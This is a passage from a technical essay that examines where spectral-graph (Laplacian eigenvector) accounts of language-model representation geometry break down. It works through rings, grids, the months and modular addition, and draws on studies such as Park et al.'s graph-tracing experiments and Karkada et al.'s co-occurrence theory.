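# Where Laplacian-eigenvector predictions of neural representation geometry break down

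## The prediction: representations laid out along a graph's smoothest eigenvectors

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the activations for a set of words form a cloud of points, often with an orderly shape. The twelve months lie near a circle, historical years lie along a rippled curve, and a linear formula can recover a city's latitude and longitude from its activation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out that such shapes appear across many architectures and tasks without an agreed explanation.

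One proposed explanation, the spectral account, starts from a graph, which is a set of items joined by links. In a graph of the months, January links to February, February to March, and so on until December links back to January. According to this account, a network places related items along the smoothest eigenvectors of a matrix built from their graph, usually the Laplacian. Anyone who has the graph can therefore compute where each item should lie and compare the result with the activations.

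The comparison involves thousands of dimensions, so it usually relies on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average of all the points and finds the direction along which they vary most, the first principal component (PC). Each later PC is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Plotting the items by their first two PCs gives the two-dimensional projection that keeps the most variance. The plot omits variation in the other directions, and high variance along a direction does not prove that the network uses it.

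### Graphs, Laplacians and energy

A graph has n nodes, here the items, and edges between some pairs of them. An edge can carry a weight wᵢⱼ, which is larger when items i and j are more closely related. The n-by-n adjacency matrix A holds the edge weights, with a zero wherever there is no edge. The degree matrix D is a diagonal matrix of each node's total edge weight. The Laplacian is L = D − A.

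Suppose a vector x gives every node one number. Multiplying x by L yields, for each node, the weighted sum of the differences between its own number and its neighbours' numbers. Multiplying by x once more collapses everything into a single quantity:

xᵀLx = sum over edges (i, j) of wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

This is the Dirichlet energy. It is small when neighbours have similar values and large when values differ sharply across edges. If each node has several coordinates, as in a neural network, the total energy is the sum of the energies of the separate coordinates. This equals the sum, over all edges, of the edge weight times the squared distance between the two nodes' points.

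An eigenvector of L is a vector z that L only rescales, so Lz = λz, where λ is the eigenvalue. For an eigenvector of length one, the energy zᵀLz equals λ. The eigenvalue therefore measures roughness, and the smooth, or low-frequency, eigenvectors have small eigenvalues.

*Spectral Graph Drawing*, a chapter of University of Pennsylvania course notes, treats each edge of a graph as a spring and considers a drawing good if it stretches the springs little. Putting all the nodes at one point would reduce the energy to zero, so the drawing needs constraints that keep the nodes spread out. The standard constraints require each coordinate vector to have mean zero and length one, and different coordinate vectors to be orthogonal. For a connected graph, the best two-dimensional drawing then uses the Laplacian eigenvectors with the two smallest nonzero eigenvalues as its horizontal and vertical coordinates.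 Koren (2005), in *Drawing Graphs by Eigenvectors*, traces the method to work by Hall in 1970.

### A ring of six nodes

A ring of six nodes, numbered 0 to 5, with every edge weight equal to 1, is a simple example. Each node has two neighbours, so the Laplacian L turns the value xᵢ into 2xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₊₁. Suppose the values follow a wave that goes k times round the ring, xᵢ = cos(2πki/6). By the usual identity for adding cosines, the two neighbours' values sum to 2cos(2πk/6) times xᵢ. L therefore multiplies the whole wave by 2 − 2cos(2πk/6), which makes the wave an eigenvector. The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue. Rajaraman (2012) proves this for a ring of any size, with n in place of 6.

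For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the formula gives 0, 1, 3 and 4. The values 1 and 3 each occur twice, once for a cosine and once for a sine, so the full list is 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4. The eigenvectors, before any rescaling to length one, are these:

| Eigenvalue | Node 0 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (cosine) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
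| 1 (sine) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| 3 (cosine) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 (sine) | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| 4 (alternating) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The constant vector has zero energy but gives every node the same value. The two vectors at eigenvalue 1 place the nodes in order around a regular hexagon. With the cosine as the horizontal coordinate and the sine as the vertical one, node 0 is at (1, 0), node 1 is at (0.5, 0.87), and so on. Every edge has length 1, so the energy is 6. Placing the nodes on the same six points in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 raises the energy to 19, because most edges now cut across the hexagon. The pair at eigenvalue 3 puts opposite nodes at the same point, so the six nodes form a triangle. In the vector at eigenvalue 4, each node has the opposite sign to both its neighbours.

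### Graph tracing in a language model

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, asked whether a language model would produce such a drawing from a prompt alone. They chose common words with no obvious connection, such as apple, sand and math, and placed them at random on a square grid, with edges between horizontal and vertical neighbours. They then took a random walk on the grid and used the resulting long sequence of words as the whole prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weights model with eight billion parameters. In this graph-tracing task, any neighbour of the current word is a correct next word. They also used a hexagonal lattice and a ring, though for the ring the prompt listed random neighbouring pairs instead of a walk. Because the words were placed at random, the model could not have learned the layout in training.

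To see the layout, the team averaged each word's activations across its occurrences in the most recent 50 tokens, at a given layer and context length. They ran a batch of prompts, one starting from each node, so that every word would appear. Then they applied PCA to the mean vectors and plotted the first two components.

With enough context, the plot takes the shape of the graph. Sixteen words on a four-by-four grid form a recognizable grid, and words on a ring form a loop. The change is clearest in the deeper layers. In one ring experiment, apple and orange, which are close in meaning, are still close together at layer 6, but by about layer 26 they are nearly opposite each other, matching their randomly assigned positions on the ring. The plotted grid is wide in the middle and narrow at the edges, which Park and colleagues attribute to frequency, since a random walk passes through the inner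 words more often than the outer ones.

As the context grew, they also tracked the Dirichlet energy of the mean activations, computed on the true graph, and the model's accuracy, meaning the total probability it gave to valid neighbours of the current word. On a 16-node grid, a 10-node ring and a 30-node hexagonal lattice, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. The context length at which this rise begins grows with the size of the graph, roughly as a power law.

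A falling energy is only partial evidence of graph structure, because the energy also falls if all the points shrink together. Park and colleagues answer that the plots show distinct points and that the energy never reaches zero. They also standardized the activations, which rules out all the points collapsing into one, and the pattern held with more noise. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, divided the energy by the summed squared distance between all pairs of words, so that uniform shrinking leaves the result unchanged. They reproduced the main result in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2, on square grids and on straight lines of 16 or 25 words. In some combinations of model and graph, the structure appeared early and then degraded. The models mostly failed to use the structure in later tasks.

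From these results, Park and colleagues drew their energy-minimization hypothesis, which formally states that, at a given layer, the Dirichlet energy of the word representations decays as the context gets longer. They also propose a broader interpretation, that the model internally minimizes energy to find the structure behind the data. If it does, and if the points do not collapse, the first two PCs should be the graph's two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors. Park and colleagues prove this under certain conditions and find a close match for grids and rings. Their interpretation is a separate claim from the measured decay, however, and it is disputed. According to *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), one critic attributes the rise in accuracy entirely to attention heads that accumulate local transition statistics, with no inference about the graph as a whole.

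### The same prediction for text statistics and for memorized graphs

In graph tracing the structure comes from the prompt, but for months and years it has to come from the training text. The cleanest theory of this concerns word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues work with a co-occurrence matrix M*, whose entry for words i and j is (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) divided by the average of Pᵢⱼ and PᵢPⱼ. Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words share a stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the words' separate frequencies, so the entry is positive when the pair occurs together more often than chance. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that the embeddings learn the top eigenvectors of M*, each scaled by the square root of the absolute value of its eigenvalue. If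 the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the part of M* that covers the months has the symmetry of a ring, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. In the data, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance. The theory then predicts that the strength of a wave with n cycles is proportional to √(1/(1 + σ²π²n²)), where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence decays. Slow waves therefore dominate, and the months form a circle in the top two PCs. Years do not repeat in a cycle, so the same reasoning gives an open curve for them. Both predictions match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to tree-like categories. The theory does not use a Laplacian, but it is closely related to one that does, because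 M* is a table of similarities, like A. On the six-node ring A = 2I − L (with I the identity matrix), so A and L have the same eigenvectors, and the largest eigenvalues of A go with the smallest of L. Koren notes that this reversal holds whenever all nodes have equal degree.

A network can also hold a graph in its weights. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks from scratch on the edges of one fixed graph, with a node as input and an adjacent node as the target. The networks arranged their node vectors by closeness in the graph as a whole, including pairs that never occurred together in training. They could have fit the data without this geometry, as a lookup table does, by giving every node an arbitrary vector and storing the edges in a weight matrix that connects those vectors. The clearest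 case was a two-layer model in the style of Node2Vec, a method for turning graphs into vectors. Its vectors lined up with the top eigenvectors of A − D, leaving out the constant one, and these are the smoothest eigenvectors of L. On a cycle and on a grid, it used only two of its 100 available dimensions. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, produced a similar but messier layout, and the team conjectures that they mix some lookup storage with the spectral geometry.

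### One formula and the choices behind it

All three cases fit one formula. Let H be the table with one row per item, each row being that item's representation. The products of every row with every other row make up the Gram matrix G = HHᵀ, and G fixes the geometry up to rotation, because the squared distance between items i and j is Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ. The spectral account then states:

G = sum over k of f(λₖ) zₖzₖᵀ

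Here λₖ and zₖ are the eigenvalues and unit-length eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, and f is a function that sets each eigenvector's weight in the geometry. Item i's coordinate along the k-th direction is √f(λₖ) · zₖ(i). After PCA removes the mean, the first PC is the eigenvector with the largest f(λₖ), the second PC is the one with the next largest, and so on.

Statisticians used the same expression before anyone applied it to language models. *Gaussian Processes on Graphs via Spectral Kernel Learning* (2020) gives it as the general form of a kernel on a graph, which is a table of similarities between nodes. *Kernel-based Inference of Functions over Graphs* (2017) describes a well-known example, the diffusion kernel, where f(λ) = exp(−σ²λ/2). In the word-embedding theory, f is the absolute value of the eigenvalue of M*.

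Any symmetric table of this kind has eigenvectors, so the formula makes a real prediction only if the graph, the matrix and f come from somewhere other than the activations. The six-node ring shows how much the geometry depends on f. With f(λ) = 1/λ, leaving out the constant vector, the pair at eigenvalue 1 carries 69% of the variance, and a plot of the first two PCs shows the hexagon. With f(λ) = exp(−λ), the share is 86%. If f is the same for every eigenvalue, the formula still holds exactly, but all six points are equally far apart and the geometry no longer reflects the ring. If f(λ) = λ, the Gram matrix is L itself, and neighbours on the ring lie farther apart than any other pairs. The spectral account therefore predicts a recognizable drawing only if it also assumes that f is largest for the smoothest eigenvectors.

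Park and colleagues knew their graph because they drew it. For the months of the year, an analyst has to choose a graph, and can link each month to the next or link all pairs with weights taken from text. The analyst also has to choose a matrix, which can be the Laplacian, the adjacency matrix, or a Laplacian rescaled by degree. These matrices have the same eigenvectors on a ring but not on a four-by-four grid, where a corner has two neighbours and an inner node has four.

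When two eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, the account does not predict particular axes. On the ring, any rotation of the cosine and sine pair is an equally good pair of eigenvectors, so the account predicts a plane and a hexagon in it, but not how the hexagon is oriented. Lastly, the analyst has to choose which dimensions to inspect. The first two PCs are customary, but when Park and colleagues repeated the ring experiment on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the ring appeared in the second and third. Searching through pairs of components until one looks like a ring gives weaker evidence than choosing the pair beforehand.

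## Which graph, which edge weights and which normalization

In the spectral account, the analyst chooses the nodes, the edge weights, and whether to normalize the Laplacian by node degree. For months, years or whole numbers, several reasonable choices lead to different predictions.

### Four candidate graphs

The most direct candidate is the graph of observed transitions, in which two words share an edge if one has directly followed the other. In graph tracing, this graph grows into the one the experimenters drew, because a long random walk crosses every edge about equally often. Early in the prompt, the two graphs can differ. The prompts for the ring list random neighbouring pairs, so the first few pairs leave the ring in separate pieces. Park and colleagues show that a graph with q pieces has q independent zero-energy vectors, each constant within every piece. The leading principal components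 (PCs) would then show which piece a word belongs to but not its place inside the piece. Park and colleagues suggest, as a loose analogy, that the jump in accuracy comes when the pieces join into one large component.

For words learned from ordinary text, the usual candidate is the co-occurrence matrix M*. Karkada and colleagues count pairs of words up to 16 words apart in Wikipedia, giving close pairs more weight than distant ones. Their M* has an entry for every pair in a vocabulary of 25,000 words, with values from −2 to 2. If a negative entry were used as an edge weight in a Laplacian, the Dirichlet energy would fall without limit as the two words moved apart, so their theory uses the eigenvectors of M* itself. This still leaves a choice of which eigenvalues to keep, because M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. An embedding model with one vector per word can reproduce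 only the part of M* with positive eigenvalues. Models such as word2vec also learn a second set of vectors for context words, which lets them keep the negative eigenvalues with their signs removed.

Text also adds edges that a simple graph would leave out. In the word embeddings, the otherwise smooth curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of articles about those years. Gemma 2 2B, a language model that reads numbers digit by digit, has similar activations for years that share their last one or two digits. These similarities amount to a second graph over the same years.

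A third candidate, from Zhang's (2025) *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, builds the edges from predictions. Its nodes are whole contexts, the text that comes before a next word. The edge between two contexts is heavy if they lead to similar probabilities for the next word. Zhang presents energy minimization on such a graph as a principle of ordinary language-model training, and the energy in graph tracing as a related case.

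The two graphs can differ sharply, however, even for the same random walk. On the six-node ring, the walk moves from each node to one of its two neighbours. Nodes 0 and 2 can therefore both lead to node 1, but the neighbours 0 and 1 have no successor in common. Suppose the edge weight is the inner product of the two nodes' lists of transition probabilities, which is one of Zhang's examples. Nodes two steps apart then have weight 0.25 and all other pairs have weight zero, so the ring splits into a triangle of even nodes and a triangle of odd nodes. Representations that followed these weights would have a first PC that separates even from odd, and the hexagon would tie for the next place with the triangle pattern. A square grid splits in the same way, into black and white squares like a chessboard's. The activations that Park and colleagues plotted look like whole rings and grids, so they resemble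 the transition graph more than the shared-successor graph.

Zhang lists several non-equivalent ways to measure how similar two contexts' predictions are. If both contexts give equal probability to the same ten words, the inner product gives an edge weight of 0.1, while the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which sums the square roots of the products of the probabilities, gives 1. A Gaussian function of the distance between the two distributions gives a positive weight even to contexts with no predictions in common, so its graph is always connected. Zhang's main spectral result applies to an upper bound on the training loss, not the loss itself, and requires rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction. Zhang notes that without some such constraint, the objective does not single out a spectral basis.

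The fourth candidate is the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers from scratch to find shortest paths in graphs of three to ten nodes. Each prompt lists a graph's edges, with a marker after each one, and then gives a start and a target. The researchers computed distances between edges from the markers' activations after the first layer, and again from the eigenvectors of the line graph's normalized Laplacian. The cosine similarity between the two sets of distances reached 0.93, 0.91 and 0.91 for models with one, two and four attention heads, using four PCs and four eigenvectors. For eight heads the best value was 0.83, with 20 PCs and seven eigenvectors.

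They then wrote a path-finding algorithm that uses the eigenvectors and no neural network. At each step it finds the edge at the current node that lies closest to any edge at the target, and moves along it. The algorithm solved 99.32% of the test problems, compared with 99.42% for the trained model, so the line-graph geometry is good enough for the task. This result does not establish whether the network uses that geometry, although some second-layer attention heads focus on the edges at the current node and at the target, as the algorithm requires.

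Cohen and colleagues call the line-graph Laplacian the most obvious guess, and their search varied the number of eigenvectors and PCs but not the matrix. A close alternative places each edge at the midpoint of its two endpoints in a drawing of the original graph. When all nodes have the same degree, these midpoints are the leading eigenvectors of the line graph, apart from the scale of each axis, so the two proposals can differ only on irregular graphs. The form of the input may also matter. In an earlier project that Cohen and colleagues mention, transformers learned to find paths in directed graphs with an algorithm that relied on distances between nodes. They suggest that the two projects may have had different results because the graphs were written differently.

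### The months without links between months

A ring of twelve nodes looks like the natural graph for the months. Karkada and colleagues tested how much the links between months matter by removing them. They replaced the measured co-occurrence probability Pᵢⱼ of every pair of months with PᵢPⱼ, the value for two unrelated words. This sets the month-by-month block of M* to zero and leaves the rest of the 25,000-word table unchanged. They then built 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered table.

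The months still form a circle in calendar order. The PCA excludes May because "may" is also a verb and its vector lies off the circle. The inner products between the month vectors are also close to the co-occurrence values that the team had deleted.

A spectral account whose graph contained only the twelve months could not have predicted this. After the deletion, that graph has no edges and its Laplacian is the zero matrix, so all arrangements of the months have zero energy and are equally smooth.

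The circle survives because other words carry the season. For an eigenvector u of M* with eigenvalue λ, the eigenvector equation gives the coordinate of word i as

u(i) = (1/λ) × sum over all words j of M*ᵢⱼ u(j)

For a month, the terms for other months are now zero, leaving a weighted sum over the rest of the vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues give the examples of "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. December therefore ends up near the winter words and August near the summer ones, which puts the months in order without any direct link between them.

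An embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table could reproduce the zeros too, but with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embedding keeps only the strongest patterns, and the season is one of them. Karkada and colleagues support this with a model in which N seasonal words are spread evenly over the year. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N, while the deletion changes only 144 entries however large N is. With enough seasonal words, a standard bound on how far eigenvectors can move implies that the leading ones hardly change.

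A smaller experiment tests the helper words on their own. The team built a table from only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, still with zeros between the months, and the months again came out in the right order. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months had no clear order. The error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of helpers, and it was lower for seasonal words than for randomly chosen ones. The positive result is slightly weakened because the team used the calendar to select the seasonal words, scoring each word by its closeness to the month vectors and taking into account each month's place in the year. The deletion in the full table does not have this problem, since it involved no selection of helpers.

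Karkada and colleagues describe this kind of change as removing all the sentences in which two months co-occur. The experiment is milder than that, because it edits the co-occurrence table and keeps the months' counts with every other word, including counts from those sentences. It also used word embeddings, and the team did not retrain a large language model without the links between months. Within those limits, the result shows that the graph producing the circle covers the whole vocabulary, and the twelve months are only a few of its nodes. An analyst who computes eigenvectors from the months alone can still get the right picture, because the months' own co-occurrence happens to follow the same seasonal pattern as the rest of the vocabulary.

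### Why a ring cannot decide between matrices

The months are also a poor test case because their graph is a ring. On any regular graph (one whose nodes all have the same degree d), such as a ring, A and L have the same eigenvectors. The normalized Laplacians share them too, because dividing by degree makes both equal to I − A/d.

On a ring the point extends to weights of every kind. Suppose the similarity of two nodes depends only on the number of steps between them, so that Sᵢⱼ = s(i − j), with s the same in both directions round the ring. Apply S to a wave that goes k times round a ring of n nodes. The value at node i is the sum over all steps m of s(m) cos(2πk(i + m)/n). The cosine of a sum splits into a product of cosines minus a product of sines. The sine terms for m and −m cancel, which leaves

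cos(2πki/n) × sum over m of s(m) cos(2πkm/n)

The first factor is the original wave, and the second is a number that does not depend on i. Every wave is therefore an eigenvector of every such table. This covers the ring with twelve edges, the complete graph whose weights decay exponentially with distance, and the predictive similarity that splits a six-node ring into triangles. In the Wikipedia data, the month block of M* approximately has this symmetry, and so do its positive part, its negative part and the absolute values of its entries. Sine waves in the month representations are therefore equally good evidence for all of these tables.

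The choice of s affects the eigenvalues, and through them the order of the waves. For example, musicians arrange the twelve notes of the Western scale in a ring by semitone and also in the circle of fifths, which links notes seven semitones apart. The two rings have the same eigenvectors, but the smoothest wave on the circle of fifths goes five times round the semitone ring. If a network placed the notes on a circle, an analyst would have to look at the order of the notes to tell which ring it was.

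In modular addition, even the order of the numbers doesn't determine which graph to use. The task is to find the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number P. Small networks often solve it with waves over the numbers 0 to P − 1, each with its own frequency, the number of times the wave goes round. How smooth a wave is depends on how the numbers are linked. When P = 59 and each number is linked to the next, a wave of frequency 7 is less smooth than waves of frequencies 1 to 6, and its Laplacian eigenvalue is 0.53. If each number is instead linked to the one 17 places further on, the ring runs 0, 17, 34, 51, 9 and so on. Since 7 × 17 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1, each step along this ring moves the same wave forward by one fifty-ninth of a turn, so it goes round exactly once. Its eigenvalue is then 0.011, and it belongs to the smoothest non-constant pair. When P is prime, every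 frequency from 1 to P − 1 has a ring on which its wave goes round once.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses this relabelling to compare neurons. After relabelling, neurons from three kinds of network trained with P = 59 all have frequency 1 and respond in qualitatively the same way. The relabelling is harmless because it preserves addition. If every number a becomes ua, for some fixed u that shares no factor with P, then ua + ub = u(a + b), so the addition table maps to itself and the task doesn't make 1 the natural neighbour of 0.

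Theory and training results agree with this. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a two-layer network and an odd prime P, that whatever nonzero frequencies are prescribed for the hidden units' waves, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of units grows, provided the phases are random. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that when a two-layer network trains on all input pairs, each neuron settles on a single frequency, and the frequencies are spread almost evenly over all the non-constant possibilities. If the neurons have similar strengths, every eigenvector then has about the same weight f, which leaves all the numbers equally far apart, as on the six-node ring. The representation as a whole therefore has no ring in it, even though the individual neurons follow Laplacian eigenvectors exactly.

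After seeing the activations, an analyst can always construct a ring on which the observed frequency is the smoothest one. The match is therefore evidence only if something independent of the activations determines the ring. For the months, co-occurrence in text determines it, since nearby months co-occur more often than distant ones, but modular addition has nothing comparable.

### The four-by-four grid

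The matrices have different eigenvectors on a square grid, where a node can have two, three or four neighbours. The four-by-four grid can be worked out by hand because it is the product of a row of four nodes and a column of four. For both L and A, multiplying an eigenvector of the row by an eigenvector of the column gives an eigenvector of the grid, and its eigenvalue is the sum of their eigenvalues.

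For L, the smoothest eigenvector of a single row is constant, with eigenvalue 0. The next has the values 0.924, 0.383, −0.383 and −0.924, with eigenvalue 0.586. Repeating these four values in every row gives one of the grid's smoothest non-constant eigenvectors, so every row has the same horizontal coordinates. Another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue gives the vertical coordinates. The drawing is a square lattice with smaller gaps at the sides than in the middle.

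For A, the leading eigenvectors are the ones with the largest eigenvalues. The first eigenvector of a single row is 0.588, 0.951, 0.951, 0.588, with eigenvalue 1.618. It is not constant, because each end node has only one neighbour. The second is 0.951, 0.588, −0.588, −0.951, with eigenvalue 0.618. The first eigenvector of the grid is positive everywhere and largest in the middle. The next two, both with eigenvalue 2.236, give the coordinates of the drawing. Each is the product of a second eigenvector in one direction and a first eigenvector in the other. The horizontal coordinates are therefore the single row's second eigenvector multiplied by 0.588 in the two outer rows and by 0.951 in the two inner rows, so an outer row runs from 0.559 to −0.559 and an inner row from 0.905 to −0.905.

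The periphery shrinks so much that the drawing folds over. A corner has the coordinate 0.951 × 0.588 = 0.559 in both directions, and the inner node diagonally next to it has the same coordinates, with the factors swapped. Each corner therefore lies on top of an inner node, and the sixteen nodes occupy only twelve points. Rotating the drawing does not separate the overlapping nodes.

The two normalized Laplacians fall in between. The random-walk version is I − D⁻¹A, where D⁻¹A replaces each node's value with the average over its neighbours. The symmetric version is I − D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), which divides each edge weight by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. They have the same eigenvalues, and dividing each entry of an eigenvector of the symmetric version by the square root of its node's degree gives an eigenvector of the random-walk version. The symmetric version therefore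 places well-connected nodes farther out than the random-walk version does.

The following table gives the horizontal coordinates of the two nodes on one side of a row. Each drawing is scaled so that the end of an inner row is at 1.

| Matrix | Inner row | Outer row | Width of outer row relative to inner row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian L | 1, 0.41 | 1, 0.41 | 100% |
| Random-walk normalized Laplacian | 1, 0.45 | 0.90, 0.40 | 90% |
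| Symmetric normalized Laplacian | 1, 0.52 | 0.73, 0.40 | 73% |
| Adjacency matrix A | 1, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.38 | 62% |

All four rows come from the same graph, which has 16 nodes and 24 edges of weight 1. The claim that activations "follow the graph's leading eigenvectors" could refer to any of them.

### Explaining Llama's narrow periphery

Park and colleagues attribute the narrow edges of Llama's grid to how often the walk visits each word. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) consider this a secondary explanation and attribute the narrowing mainly to a change in the graph itself.

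In Yang and colleagues' simplified transformer, attention replaces a word's vector with an average of its neighbours' vectors. A neighbour that the walk has visited twice as often counts twice as much, because it appears twice as often in the prompt. This averaging corresponds to a graph with edge weights w_xy π_x π_y, where w_xy is the original weight and π_x is word x's long-run share of the visits. They prove that, under certain assumptions about attention, the representations converge to the leading eigenvectors of a normalized matrix built from these weights. Visit frequency is therefore still part of the explanation, and they add an account of how it affects the geometry.

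Their definition of π contains a slip that matters on a grid. They define π as both the stationary distribution of the walk and the Perron vector of the adjacency matrix (the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue), scaled to sum to 1. The two are the same on a regular graph but differ on the four-by-four grid, because the stationary distribution of a random walk on an undirected graph is proportional to degree. The stationary distribution is 0.042 at a corner, 0.063 at other border nodes and 0.083 at inner nodes, while the Perron vector is 0.036, 0.059 and 0.095.

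If π were the Perron vector, the symmetric normalization would cancel the reweighting. The total reweighted edge weight at node x would be π_x times the sum of π over its neighbours. That sum is λπ_x, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A, so the total is λπ_x². The normalization divides each weight w_xy π_x π_y by the square root of the product of the two nodes' totals, which is λπ_x π_y. The result is w_xy/λ, the original adjacency matrix divided by a constant. The explanation therefore works only if π is proportional to degree. This is also the correct meaning of π in the argument, where it is the limit of how often each word has appeared. With π proportional to degree, an edge between two inner nodes is 16/6, or about 2.7, times as heavy as an edge at a corner.

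With the degrees, the leading eigenvectors of the normalized reweighted matrix do have a narrow periphery. On the four-by-four grid, the outer rows are 63% as wide as the inner ones. But the convergence theorem applies to each word's vector multiplied by the square root of the total reweighted edge weight at its node, so the eigenvector entries must be divided by that square root to give the words' own coordinates. This removes most of the narrowing. The ends of an outer row are then 95% as far apart as the ends of an inner row, and its two middle nodes are 91% as far apart as their counterparts. (With the Perron vector, the division would remove all of the narrowing.) Yang and colleagues plot the eigenvectors of the normalized matrix next to Llama's activations and report close agreement. By this calculation, their mechanism predicts the right direction of the effect, but a 5% difference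 in width would be hard to see in a plot.

They also present the second and third eigenvectors of the original adjacency matrix as the ideal, undistorted grid. On any square grid larger than two by two, those eigenvectors are already compressed at the edges. The eigenvectors of L, the matrix that Park and colleagues use, give the regular lattice.

Karkada and colleagues reached the same shape by another route, computing the geometry of a four-by-four grid in which co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance. The centre was faithful but the edges were distorted, as in Llama. The team hypothesizes that the model collects co-occurrence statistics from the prompt and does something similar to factorizing the resulting table. In a simplified version where the similarity of two nodes halves with each step along the grid, the outer rows are 78% as wide as the inner ones. Border nodes have fewer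 close neighbours, so their entries in the similarity table's leading eigenvectors are smaller.

The narrow periphery is therefore evidence against L as the whole explanation of Llama's layout. It does not distinguish among the adjacency matrix, the normalized Laplacians, the reweighted graph and the co-occurrence table, because all of them produce some narrowing. Separating them would require fixing in advance which coordinates each proposal predicts, then measuring the widths of the rows in the activations and comparing the ratios.

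### One network, two groupings

Statisticians who use eigenvectors to find groups in networks have met this problem on a much larger scale. In *On a 'Two Truths' Phenomenon in Spectral Graph Clustering*, Priebe, Park and colleagues (2018) studied 114 maps of human brain connections, made from two scans of each of 57 people. After processing, each map had about 40,000 nodes, representing small brain regions, and about two million edges. Every node was labelled by hemisphere (left or right) and tissue (grey or white matter).

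For each map, the team embedded the nodes with the leading eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix and, separately, with those of the symmetric normalized Laplacian, then ran the same clustering method on both. In almost all of the maps, the Laplacian clusters agreed better with the hemispheres, and the adjacency clusters agreed better with the tissues. However, an automatic rule chose between 2 and 20 eigenvectors for the adjacency matrix and between 30 and 60 for the Laplacian. The team also compared the methods with two dimensions and two clusters each, which removes this difference, on simulated networks. These networks had four blocks, one for each combination of hemisphere and tissue, with connection rates taken from the averaged brain data. The Laplacian recovered the hemispheres almost perfectly in more than 95% of runs, and the adjacency matrix did the same for the tissues.

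The grouping by hemisphere has what the team calls affinity structure, in which each group has many connections inside it and few to the other group. The grouping by tissue has core-periphery structure, in which one group is densely connected inside and all other connections are sparse. The core and periphery differ mainly in how well connected their nodes are, and dividing by degree removes much of that difference. The small grid has a mild form of the same contrast. The first eigenvector of its adjacency matrix is 0.35 at a corner and 0.90 in the middle, so it mostly reflects how central a node is, while the first eigenvector of L is constant.

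Priebe and colleagues treat both groupings as true and recommend computing both. That advice suits exploring a graph but is awkward for the spectral account, which is supposed to predict where a neural network will place each item. *Beyond the Laplacian* (2025), a study of how the choice of matrix affects node classification by graph neural networks, notes that most work uses only one kind of spectral embedding, usually the Laplacian by default. If a model's representations separated a well-connected core from its periphery, an analyst who compared them only with Laplacian eigenvectors could conclude that the model had not learned the graph.

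## Which eigenvectors appear, and how strongly

The choice of graph and matrix fixes the eigenvectors but not their weights f(λₖ), which determine which eigenvectors appear in the first few principal components (PCs). The weights depend on how the network learns, and two proposals with the same eigenvectors can assign them different weights.

### What energy minimization leaves open

Park and colleagues derive their prediction about PCs from a theorem on energy minimization, and the theorem needs the weights as an input. Any table of representations H is a sum of patterns. Each pattern has a unit-length vector uₖ over the nodes and a size σₖ, called a singular value, and the squared sizes are the weights. In these terms the Dirichlet energy is

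E(H) = sum over k of σₖ² E(uₖ)

Without a constraint, the cheapest H sets every σₖ to zero, which gives no ring or grid.

The theorem avoids this collapse by requiring the k-th largest singular value to be at least εₖ, for numbers ε₁ > ε₂ > … > εₛ > 0 chosen in advance. Larger singular values only raise the energy, so at the minimum the first s singular values equal these bounds and the rest are zero. The energy is lowest when the largest singular value goes with the smoothest eigenvector, the second largest with the next smoothest, and so on. PCA removes the constant eigenvector, so the first PC is the smoothest non-constant eigenvector and the second PC is the next smoothest.

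The theorem shows that smoother eigenvectors take the larger sizes, assuming that the sizes are unequal and that s of them are above zero. If all the minimums were equal, the s smoothest eigenvectors would still appear, but with equal variance, and PCA could return them in any order or mixture. The formal statement also overstates the number of PCs by one, because one of the s sizes goes to the constant vector. That leaves s − 1 PCs, so a two-dimensional picture needs at least three imposed sizes.

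Other constraints on the same energy give other weights. If H has weight fₖ on the k-th Laplacian eigenvector, its energy is the sum of λₖfₖ, and simple calculus gives the best weights in each case:

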